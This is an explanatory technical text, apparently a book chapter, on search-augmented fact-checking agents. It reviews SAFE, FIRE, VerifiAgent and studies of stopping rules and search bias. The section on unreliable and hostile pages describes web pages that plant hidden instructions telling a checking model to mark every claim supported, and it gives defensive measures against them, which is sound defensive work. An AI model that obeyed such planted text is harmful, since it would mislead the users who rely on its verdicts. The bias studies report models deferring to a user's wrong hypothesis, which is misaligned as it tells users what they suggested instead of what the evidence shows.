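A claim extractor can produce different lists of claims from the same text. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. They also had two people read 300 extracted claims, and both independently judged that 24 were not claims.

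An agent can catch many of these mistakes by comparing the list with the draft before it searches. It should check whether the draft implies each claim, which would expose the invented engineer, and whether the claims together cover everything in the sentence, which would expose the missing percentage. Language models do the first comparison fairly well. *Towards Effective Extraction* compared the model's judgments with human labels for 80 claims and found five disagreements. In three of the five, the model had passed a claim that the text did not imply.

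### SAFE, the reference pipeline

Most later systems compare themselves with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They built it to score long answers, not to correct them, but a correcting agent needs the same steps:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the answer into individual facts.
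2. **Complete.** The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own.
3. **Filter.** The model drops facts that are irrelevant to the user's question.
4. **Search.** For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query, five times by default.
5. **Judge.** The model reasons over all the results and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

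SAFE would rewrite the second bridge claim, "Anna Reed designed it", as a self-contained statement and classify it as relevant to a question about the bridge. It might search for the bridge's designer and then for Reed's other work. If no page named a designer, it would label the claim "not supported", the same label it gives to a claim that the evidence contradicts.

The verdicts feed into a score that rewards both accuracy and detail. If S of the T facts in an answer are supported, then:

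P = S / T

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

P is precision, the share of facts that are supported. K is the number of supported facts that counts as a full answer, so recall, R_K, rises with each supported fact until the answer has K of them. An answer with 40 supported facts out of 50 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 64, its recall is 0.625 and its F1@K is 0.70. Amatya and colleagues set K at about 20, the median number of claims in an earlier set of responses. They found that taking the median from a different set of models changed the scores of the same responses by more than 0.1.

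SAFE agreed with paid human raters on 72% of facts, according to *Agentic Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) for LLMs*, Greyling's summary published by the software company Kore.ai. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. Rating 496 answers cost $64.57 for GPT-3.5-Turbo calls and $31.74 for searches, or about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human ratings.

The 72% therefore measures agreement with the raters rather than SAFE's accuracy, since the raters were wrong in many of the disagreements. But the comparison was uneven because SAFE could search the web, while the human raters, who came from the FActScore project, had to work from preset Wikipedia pages. Greyling reproduces one disagreement, over the claim that the contributions of the actress Elsa Pataky "have been significant". The rater marked it unsupported because her Wikipedia article doesn't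 explicitly say so. SAFE searched for her career and charity work and marked it supported. A stricter splitter would have dropped the claim as an opinion. The result shows that an agent with a search engine can beat people restricted to one page, but not that it can beat people who can search too.

### What later work found about SAFE

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, removed this handicap. Three people with full internet access judged each of 786 facts from biographies by majority vote. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, which checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search only if that page doesn't support it.

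| Method | Agreement with people (%) | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97 | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48 | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31 | $0.07 | 7.2 |

SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the extra text sometimes distracted the model. They also credit BAFE's use of Wikipedia, because a full article gives more context than the short extracts on a results page. The test cannot separate these explanations because BAFE differs from SAFE in both respects. The test also covers only biographies, for which Wikipedia is unusually good.

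SAFE's splitting has drawn more criticism than its searching. Its splitting prompt was nearly identical to FActScore's, which was designed for biographies. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare SAFE's claims with VeriScore's for 120 texts of eight kinds. The judges preferred VeriScore's claims in 93% of judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the judges had to prefer the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce, and the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance filter to save money.

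They had separate doubts about that filter. Across five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one answer about beautifully decorated castles, it removed the dates of a castle in Sicily that the writer had given as an example. The sample includes only about 23 removed claims, but Amatya and colleagues found similar results with their own relevance filter. Human readers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

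Without a filter, a model can raise its score by padding, because VeriScore gives full credit to true statements that don't answer the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of questions. These figures overstate the padding, because the filter often removed good claims too.

An agent that corrects a draft needs the relevance filter less than a scoring system does, because a reader may believe a false statement even when it is off topic.

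### Which tool fits which claim

SAFE's only tool is Google, so it would search even for the percentage in the bridge draft. Search is a poor choice there because few people publish comparisons of two particular bridges. Different kinds of claims need different tools, and even a positive result from the right tool proves only part of what a reader wants to know.

| Kind of claim | Tool | What a positive result proves | What it leaves open |
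|---|---|---|---|
| Event, person, place or date | Web search and page reading | A source states the claim | Whether the source is right, current and independent |
| Quantity or comparison | Calculator or code interpreter | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs are right and the formula fits the wording |
| Behaviour of a program | Code interpreter | The program did this, on this input and in this version | Other inputs, versions and machines |
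| Mathematical statement | Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what the draft says |
| Record or reference | Database or citation index | An entry with these details exists | Whether the entry is accurate and the cited work supports the sentence |

For the fifth bridge claim, one line of code gives 412/350 = 1.177, so the Velmere Bridge is 17.7 per cent longer than the Ostrin Bridge, not 15 per cent as the draft says. Rounding doesn't explain the error, since 17.7 rounds to 18, or to 20 if the writer was rounding to the nearest five. The agent should record that this result depends on the lengths in claims 3 and 4, and repeat the calculation if either changes.

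Code can also give a false sense of certainty, because a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong quantity, as CRITIC's mathematics results showed. The agent has to translate the sentence into a formula, and if it had divided the difference by 412 instead of 350, it would have reproduced the draft's own figure.

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists one system, HERMES, that checks mathematical reasoning with one. It needs a translator as well as a prover because the reasoning is written in ordinary language. If a proof passes, its logic is sound, but the translation may still be wrong. For example, if the draft says "for all numbers" and the formal version covers only positive ones, the checker has verified a narrower claim. A failed attempt shows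 little, because the statement may be true even though the prover found no proof.

The agent needs to check each reference in two ways. It first searches an index for a paper with the given title, authors and year, which catches many invented citations. A missing entry suggests that the citation is invented but doesn't prove it, because no index covers everything. If the paper exists, the agent must then open it and read the relevant passage to check that it supports the sentence that cites it.

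A search may not settle a claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% open. The researchers then read the full pages behind the results for 15 of the open claims, which settled only one. Of the other 14, two were too vague to check, and more searching turned up weak contrary evidence for one of the remaining 12.

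A failed search is a bad reason to call a claim false. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two readers agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, counting only claims on which the readers agreed with each other. If no page names the designer of the Velmere Bridge, a claim about who designed it lacks support but may still be true.

### Agents that choose their own tools

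*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) presents an agent that checks whole answers instead of separate claims. It first lists the information given in the question and what must be found, breaks the answer into steps, and looks for gaps or contradictions. Then it picks a Python interpreter, a search engine or a symbolic solver (a program that works out what follows from statements in formal logic), solves the problem again with that tool, and compares the two results. It can call tools any number of times before it labels the answer correct or incorrect.

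The researchers tested each part using GPT-4o for both answering and checking. The tests were competition mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles (ProverQA) and yes-or-no questions that depend on several everyday facts (StrategyQA).

| Share of answers judged correctly (%) | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single checking prompt | 75 | 75 | 78 |
| VerifiAgent without tools | 75 | 74 | 78 |
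| VerifiAgent without the first review | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| VerifiAgent | 85 | 77 | 84 |

Without tools, the structured review did no better than a simple request to check the answer. Tools added ten points in mathematics, six on everyday facts and three in logic. On HotpotQA, the full system judged 61% of answers correctly, compared with 56% for the single prompt, and only 56% of the answers the system approved were right.

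VerifiAgent had an easy choice of tools on tests that each contain one kind of problem. It used search for every StrategyQA question, the solver for every ProverQA puzzle and Python for 98.6% of its tool calls on MATH. A draft like the one about the bridges mixes several kinds of problem, and the closest test to that is the mixed collection ReWild. There the agent used Python for 84.5% of its calls, the solver for 11.2% and search for 4.3%, and it scored 78%, only two points above the single prompt. Han and colleagues don't report how often it picked the right tool.

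Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, did measure what poor choices cost. Their system, RewardAgent, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A component called the router reads the request and decides which checks to run. One check covers facts and the other covers explicit limits, such as a maximum length. The system adds the results to a score from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer:

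r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r_RM is the preference score, and aᵢ is the result of each check the router selected. The researchers set λ and all the weights wᵢ to 1.

The agent checks only the points where the two answers differ, which saves searches when choosing between them but misses any error they share. If one answer gives 1931 as the year the Velmere Bridge opened and the other gives 1933, the agent searches for the year but not for the bridge's length, on which they agree. To check explicit limits, the model writes a short Python program that tests the answer, and rewrites the program if it fails to run.

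The researchers then replaced the router with the correct choice of check for each test, an oracle setting. With the small model Llama3-8B, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, and from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench, which includes pairs that differ in factual accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, the gains were only about two and four points. Llama3-8B was much better at running the checks than at choosing which one to run. A developer who knows that a task always needs the same check can hard-code it.

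RewardAgent can draw its evidence from Google or from the model's memory, and memory did slightly better overall. With GPT-4o mini, adding search lowered the JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7%. With Llama3-8B, it raised that score from 52.9% to 55.2% but lowered both RM-Bench scores by more than three points. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results misled the models. Chance may also have played a part. Search should hardly matter in the tests of explicit limits, yet adding it lowered GPT-4o mini's score by more than ten points on one subset and raised it by more than ten on another. The finding may not generalise, since real search results beat self-written evidence in CRITIC.

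### The same agent with a different search provider

Developers often treat search services as interchangeable. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested this by giving the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 difficult questions three times, once each with search results from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. The prompt, the ten-round limit and the tool for opening pages stayed the same.

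The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but it got only ten right with all three providers. It got another 12 right with exactly two and 22 with only one, making 44 right with at least one. The results page from its first search alone contained enough to answer 24 questions with Brave, 12 with Tavily and nine with Firecrawl. Brave's longer extracts gave the agent about three times as much text as Firecrawl's, so it is unclear from this study whether Brave found better pages or just showed more text from them.

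More text can also add distractions. One question was how many times Blake Shelton had won during a certain period. A Brave extract listed the five relevant seasons, but nearby extracts repeated his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine.

The study ran each provider only once, so some of the turnover may come from variation between runs rather than from the search services. Repeating the Brave run would have shown how much. The 44 is also an upper limit that no one could reach in practice, because it assumes knowing which of the three answers to trust. Still, a checking agent that passed its tests with one provider should be retested after a switch, and the overall score alone may not show the change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark that ranks models on factual accuracy, gives every model the same search engine for this reason.

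*PASS-FC* (2025) notes that Google's results may shift over time, so the same claim can get a different verdict next month even with the same provider. Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, tried to gain more control by running their own search software. It sends two queries per claim to five public search engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo, and pools the results. Developers can fix the software's settings and pay nothing per search, but the search engines themselves still change.

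On a test of 50 answers, FactSearch with GPT-4 labelled 91.1% of claims correctly. FacTool, an older system, had scored 84.1% with GPT-4 and Google results. Little can be inferred about the search engines from this comparison, because Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's figures from its 2023 paper rather than rerunning the system.

Of the answers FactSearch approved as entirely true, 76.9% were, compared with 87.5% for FacTool. Fang and Mackenzie attribute this to caution, since the system rejects a claim when sources conflict. But caution would make it reject more true answers, and the lower figure means that a larger share of the answers it approved contained an error. The figures for whole answers are also hard to rely on, because the reported accuracy, precision and recall cannot all come from a single run on 50 answers.

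The choice of source can matter more than the choice of provider. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A factuality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which source was used.

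### Unreliable and hostile pages

A web search finds more support for claims than a Wikipedia search does, partly because the web contains more information and partly because it contains more mistakes. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an agent that takes the top ten results for each query and looks up each site's factual-reliability rating. It keeps only sites rated "mostly factual" or higher, which are the top three of six grades. It then extracts text from the pages themselves, because search result snippets often lack context.

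Filtering by site rating removes some bad sources, but a rating covers a publisher as a whole rather than each statement it publishes. A respected newspaper can repeat a wrong date, and a local archive with the only good record of the Velmere Bridge may have no rating. Agreement among sites is also weaker evidence than it seems if they copied from one another. Five travel pages that give 1931 in the same words probably amount to one source. An agent does better to look for the origin of a statement and to prefer records made by people in a position to know.

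Some pages are written to deceive human readers with false text, or to manipulate a language model with instructions, such as a hidden line telling it to mark every claim as supported. A ReAct agent is exposed to such instructions because retrieved text enters the same context as the developer's instructions. The model has to distinguish evidence from instructions, and it can make mistakes.

Developers can limit the damage by clearly marking retrieved text as quoted material and telling the model to take facts from it but never instructions. Since the model may still follow a planted instruction, the software should also restrict what the agent can do. An agent that can only read pages and return verdicts may still give a wrong verdict, but it can do much less harm than one that can also send email or edit files. For important claims, the agent should require a second, independent source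 and show the user the passage behind each verdict, so the user can spot a page that looks wrong.

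## Writing search queries and deciding when to stop

In every cycle of the ReAct loop, a checking agent has to decide whether to search again and what to search for. A badly worded query can turn up a page that only seems to support the claim. The agent may miss a page that refutes the claim if it stops too early, while searching for too long wastes money and fills its context with text that may mislead it.

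### One claim through the loop

The first claim in the invented bridge draft is that the Velmere Bridge opened in 1931. The most obvious query is the claim itself, so suppose the agent searches for "Velmere Bridge opened 1931". The top result is an archive page with a one-line extract that gives 1931 as the year construction ended. In single-pass retrieval, a system searches once, using the claim as the query, and then gives a verdict. Such a system would probably label this claim "supported" because the bridge and the year both match.

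A ReAct agent can go further:

1. It compares the extract with the claim and notes that the extract dates the end of building, while the claim is about the opening. The missing fact is when traffic first crossed the bridge.
2. It searches for "Velmere Bridge opening to traffic", without a year. The same page comes up with a different extract, which says that the bridge admitted traffic in 1933.
3. It opens the page and reads both sentences in context, to make sure that they describe the same bridge and that 1933 wasn't a reopening after repairs.
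4. It stops, because the page answers the question directly and also suggests where the draft's date came from.

Search engines favour text that shares words with the query, so adding "1931" favours sentences containing that year, even if they describe a different event. The agent can avoid this with a neutral query, which describes the fact it needs without suggesting an answer. It can then check whether any other source gives the draft's date of 1931 for the opening.

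The search for evidence on the second claim, that Anna Reed designed the bridge, has no such natural end. No source names a designer, but the agent could always try one more query, about the builders, the local newspaper or Reed's other work. The agent therefore needs a rule for stopping without an answer.

The draft's explanation can supply search terms. If, according to the draft, Reed designed the bridge while working for a railway company, the agent could search for that company's records. But the explanation isn't evidence, because the same model wrote it and the claim, and both may be made up.

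### Checking every condition

Some answers have to meet several conditions at once, and an agent may stop after confirming only a few of them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, address this by having a model split the question into separate conditions before it has any answer to defend. The model then searches for a candidate answer and checks it against each condition, using the labels "supported", "not found" and "contradicted". "Supported" requires retrieved text that explicitly confirms the condition. The score is the share of conditions supported:

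s = (1/m) · Σ φ(jᵢ)

Here m is the number of conditions, jᵢ is the label for condition i, and φ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two labels. If s = 1, the system stops and returns the answer. Otherwise it tries another candidate, up to a fixed number. If none scores 1, it returns the one with the highest score.

Wrong answers often have partial support. In a sample of five wrong answers from each model, 43% of GPT-5-mini's checks and 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's returned "supported". When Zhao and colleagues counted missing evidence ("not found") as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, fell from 60.5% to 50.5%.

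FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%, using up to four candidate answers per question. Most of that gain comes from having several attempts, since asking the model to combine four answers into one reached 66.3%.

The condition-by-condition check also exposed errors in the benchmark. One question described the writer of an article about an animated film as the winner of an architecture medal. The system found no evidence that they were the same person, and human reviewers confirmed that they were two people with the same name. Another question asked for a video game player's former team, and more than one team fitted. The researchers found questions with more than one valid answer by turning off early stopping, which ends the search at the first fully supported answer.

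### Letting the model decide when it knows enough

SAFE, the reference pipeline described earlier, runs five searches for every claim, however easy the claim is. FIRE, the system of Xie and colleagues, lets the model choose after each step. The model receives the claim and the evidence so far, reasons in writing, and then outputs either a verdict or one new query:

f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if the model is confident; a new query, if it is not

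Here c is the claim, E is the collected evidence and k is what the model already knows. E starts empty, so the model can give a verdict without searching. If it reaches the maximum number of searches, a second prompt instructs it to give a verdict. The only verdicts are true and false, so FIRE's verdict on Anna Reed would be a guess.

The researchers compared the systems on 559 claims from three datasets, using models from 2024. The last column covers only FacTool-QA, the dataset where the two systems differed most.

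| System and model | Model cost | Search cost | Hours | False claims caught, FacTool-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 | 79 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 | 59 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 | 77 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 | 71 |

Xie and colleagues report that, on average, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with several older systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. Compared with SAFE alone, the factors are about 3 and 15 with GPT-4o-mini, and about 2 and 5 with GPT-4o.

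FIRE and SAFE had similar accuracy overall, but with the cheaper model FIRE missed about 11 more of the 56 false claims in FacTool-QA than SAFE did. The researchers reviewed 135 errors and traced 16 to false information the model had learned in training and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

The model's confidence also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged most claims in one dataset without searching when it wrote out its reasoning, but it searched at least once for most of them when the prompt told it to output only the result. The claims were the same, so this kind of confidence is a weak guide to whether the evidence is sufficient.

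Requiring the model to search at least once did not improve overall scores on a separate set of 631 claims, and it nearly doubled the search cost, from $0.44 to $0.83. The model caught slightly more false claims (78% instead of 74%) but also rejected more true ones. This may still be worthwhile for someone who wants to catch errors and can review the false alarms.

Models often repeated earlier queries even though the prompt told them to look for new information. FIRE compares consecutive queries and results, and stops searching when two in a row are nearly the same. This simpler rule cut the search cost from $0.44 to $0.29 with no meaningful change in accuracy. Asking the model for more varied queries didn't help.

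### Step limits and evidence memory

A fixed limit guarantees that the agent stops. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a ReAct agent five steps per claim and then forces a verdict. The limit matters most for models that don't stop by themselves. Llama models often repeated the same tool calls until the context was so long that they gave wrong verdicts even after retrieving the right evidence. OpenAI's open-weight models seldom used the tools and relied on memory instead.

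With only five steps, the agent has few chances to correct a vague first query. MERMAID therefore first has a second agent list the claim's topic and the people, things and relations in it. When Cao and colleagues removed this second agent, the queries became less specific, and the average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell by 0.03 on each of three datasets.

The system also avoids some searches by reusing evidence from earlier claims. It stores each passage under the names in the claim. When a new claim contains the same names, the system retrieves matching passages by keyword, ranks their sentences by similarity in meaning, and shows the best ones to the agent before the first search. In the bridge draft, a page the agent opened for the first claim might also give the designer or the length, which the agent could then see without searching again.

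With GPT-5-mini, the memory cut tool calls across five datasets from 1,840 to 948, and F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.06. The reduction depended on how much the claims had in common. Tool calls fell by 76% on BingCheck but only 26% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims.

The researchers also gave the memory to a small Llama model that had no tools, and its F1 on FactCheck-Bench rose from 0.54 to 0.65. GPT-5-mini had built that memory while checking the same dataset, so the result shows that a weak model can use evidence collected by a stronger one, but not how well old evidence helps in checking new claims. A wrong or outdated passage in memory can also affect the checking of every later claim that mentions the same name, a risk the experiment did not measure.

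### Estimating what one more search would gain

A low-confidence claim isn't always worth another search, because there may be nothing to find. Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, try to estimate the benefit in advance. After each verdict, their system, SEAC, calculates:

aₜ = uₜ + gₜ − C

Here uₜ is the risk of stopping now, a number from 0 to 1 based on the model's confidence, how well the evidence covers the claim, and any conflicts between passages. gₜ is the expected gain from another search, and C is the cost of that search. The system searches again if aₜ is above a threshold T and it has searches left.

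The expected gain comes from experience. After each extra search, the system records how much the situation improved:

δ = (u before − u after) + (q after − q before) − C

Here, q is a score for the quality of the evidence. To calculate gₜ, the system finds the 20 most similar earlier cases and averages their δ values, giving more weight to closer matches. The researchers set C to 0.10 and T to 0.56. A claim with a stopping risk of 0.5 gets another search if similar cases gained 0.2 on average (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6), but not if they gained 0.1. The formulas subtract C twice, once in δ and once in aₜ, so the system searches a little less often than the stated value of C implies.

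The system has no access to the right answers, so δ measures whether the evidence looked better, not whether the verdict improved. Still, verdicts tended to improve more when δ was higher. Among 600 extra searches, accuracy rose by 14 points in the fifth with the highest δ and fell by four points in the fifth with the lowest.

On 300 SciFact claims, extra searches corrected 52 wrong verdicts but made 18 right ones wrong. SEAC's overall accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 66.7% for the best competing system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The correction and error counts don't fully account for this result, because they imply an accuracy of only 65.7% after the extra searches. SEAC's gains on FEVER and on LIAR, a collection of political statements, were smaller but statistically significant.

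The evidence that SEAC chooses well when to stop is weaker than its scores suggest. In the main comparison, it averaged one extra search per claim on both SciFact and LIAR. One was the maximum on LIAR, so the system almost always ran the extra search there. Always running one extra search would have given the same average on both datasets. The system often stopped without an extra search only on FEVER, where it averaged 0.64.

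### Requiring a minimum score

After many failed searches, a model may stop searching and guess. To prevent this, *SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a tool called Check, which scores how well the collected evidence supports a proposed answer, from 0 to 100. The agent may answer only if the score is above 90. Otherwise it must search further or decline to give a definite answer. Under this rule, an agent checking the claim about Anna Reed could report that it had found nothing.

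The results don't show how much Check contributes, because the researchers didn't test the system without it. A score of 91 doesn't mean the answer has a 91% chance of being right, since a language model's scores need not match its accuracy. The FineVerify experiments give some reason to prefer separate checks. When at least one candidate answer was right, GPT-5-mini picked a right one 90.7% of the time by checking each condition, compared with 87.1% by giving each answer a single score. Gemini 3 Flash also did better with separate checks, but by a smaller margin.

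Training can also change when an agent stops. SearchArt found during training that many overlong runs came from repetitive searches that found little, and penalised them. It also rewarded runs of moderate length, giving the full reward to those that used between 20% and 70% of the allowed steps. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, the median run stayed at 20 steps after training, while the longest tenth of runs grew from at least 81 steps to about 99. The trained agent apparently took the extra steps on the harder questions.

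A minimum score can't correct one-sided searching. If every query about the Velmere Bridge contained "1931", the agent could collect several pages with that year, and the wrong date could get a high score.

### What a wrong hypothesis does to a search

A claim gives the checking agent a hypothesis before it has seen any evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured what happens when that hypothesis is wrong. They used a program to create small document collections about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They made 600 collections for the main experiments, 200 for each of three biases, and another 400 for a follow-up test.

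In the hypothesis test, each collection had three documents supporting the right answer, three supporting a wrong one, and others that were irrelevant. One question was who wrote the fictional "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Firsthand records from the time named the right author, and later records named someone else. The agent had a keyword search tool, which returned up to three results with short extracts, and a tool for opening documents. It could make eight tool calls in total.

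The agent answered each question twice, the first time with only the question. The other time, the user also said who they believed the author was, naming the wrong person, but added that they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. Counter-evidence means any document that supports the right answer. The first three columns show how many percentage points the wrong hypothesis lowered each measure by, so a negative number is an increase.

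| Model | Accuracy | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened it | Wrong answer despite opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
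| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The researchers detected no loss of accuracy for the last three models. They also tested Claude Fable 5 but left it out of this comparison because it returned many empty responses and did so twice as often without the hypothesis as with it.

The six models that lost accuracy failed at different points. The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries when given the wrong hypothesis, compared with 14% without the hypothesis. This is the same mistake as searching for "opened 1931". The share of Luna's searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%. Part of this effect comes from the search tool, which matched keywords and so favoured documents containing the name the agent typed. A search engine that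 matches meaning might produce a smaller effect.

When given the wrong hypothesis, Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but didn't open it. It opened such a document in 25.5% of runs with the hypothesis and 58% without it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly found and opened the documents, but they gave the wrong answer more often with the hypothesis than without it. When MiniMax opened counter-evidence, it chose the suggested name in 45% of runs with the hypothesis and 23% without it.

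A correct hint from the user generally raised accuracy, by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. This is a concern for a checker, because if a model leans towards whatever answer it is given, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is true. The hints came from a user, so the models may have been deferring to a person rather than defending a hypothesis. When the models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and mixed, and the only statistically clear one was a gain for GLM-5. The experiment did not test claims from a draft, which fall somewhere between these two cases.

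Still, the runs without a hypothesis started from a neutral question, and a developer can have a checking agent do the same. The software can turn "The Velmere Bridge opened in 1931" into "When did the Velmere Bridge open?", let the agent search for the answer, and only then reveal the draft's date for comparison.

### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu also tried two instructions on six of the models, with the wrong hypothesis still in place. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The changes are in percentage points.

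| Model | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Seek counter-evidence: runs that opened it | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
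| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |

For the GPT-5.6 models, the first instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy by leading them to documents they had missed. The second helped them less, probably because an agent can only read both sides if its searches have found both. GLM-5 opened almost no additional documents but still improved by 30 points, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. GLM-5 had also refused to choose an answer in about a fifth of its runs, and part of its gain may come from choosing an answer more often.

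MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why. An instruction that greatly improves one model can therefore harm another, so developers should test its effect on accuracy with the model they use, rather than only checking that the agent opens opposing sources.

These tests were exploratory and used very short documents, with a median of 17 or 18 words. On real web pages, the decisive sentence may be deep in a long text, so the effects could be considerably larger or smaller. Language models also graded the answers, although their grades agreed well with known labels in a separate check.

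### The order of results

The order of the search results can also mislead an agent. In a second test, the first results page always contained the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the document supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. The agent had three tool calls, including the search, so it could open at most two documents after one search.

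Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and 66.0 for MiniMax. The effect on GLM-5 was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of its runs. The direction of the effect on Fable 5 is uncertain because of missing responses.

A wrong hypothesis had not measurably harmed Claude Opus 5, but its rate of wrong answers rose by 26 percentage points when the wrong document came first. With that order, it opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the others. MiniMax chose the wrong answer in 66% of the runs even when it had opened such a document.

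When the models received all the evidence at the start instead of having to search for it, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This comparison changed several things at once, because the models also had complete texts instead of extracts and no limit on tool calls. The result still suggests that having the software open every result on the first page, or shuffle the results, would be a simple way to keep the search engine's ranking from determining what the agent reads.

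### Earlier work on a dead end

An agent can also spend a long search following the wrong lead. The third test used questions that required four linked documents. One question was which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. The correct lead went from the curator to her biography and then to the organisation. A false lead went through the event's organising committee to an unrelated company.

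Before the agent began, the researchers put ten earlier searches along the false trail in its context. For comparison, they gave it ten irrelevant searches of about the same length, or no search history. They then recorded whether any of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail. This measures whether the agent changed direction, but not whether its final answer was correct.

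Without a history, all nine models tested found the right route every time. After the irrelevant searches, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of runs. After the false trail, Qwen3-Next's rate fell to 23.5%, seven other models' rates fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax's did not fall. The irrelevant history was just as long as the false trail, so the false trail's content had an effect beyond that of context length.

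In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. Handing a stalled search to a second agent may therefore not help if that agent also receives the first one's notes. Restarting with only the claim and the useful passages may work better. SearchArt similarly deletes the whole history of tool calls and restarts the search when its context grows too long. Its developers introduced this to save space, and neither they nor Xiao and Yu tested whether it helps a stalled search.

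## Judging a claim against the evidence found

When the search stops, the agent must decide what the few passages it found establish about the claim. It can get this wrong even after a good search, by misreading a passage that answers the question or by mistaking a passage on the right topic for one that settles the claim.

### Verdicts for the bridge claims

Most systems use three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators to consider only the sentences they had selected as evidence. The verdict was "supported" if those sentences gave strong reason to believe the claim and "refuted" if they gave stronger reason to think it false. "Not enough information" was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

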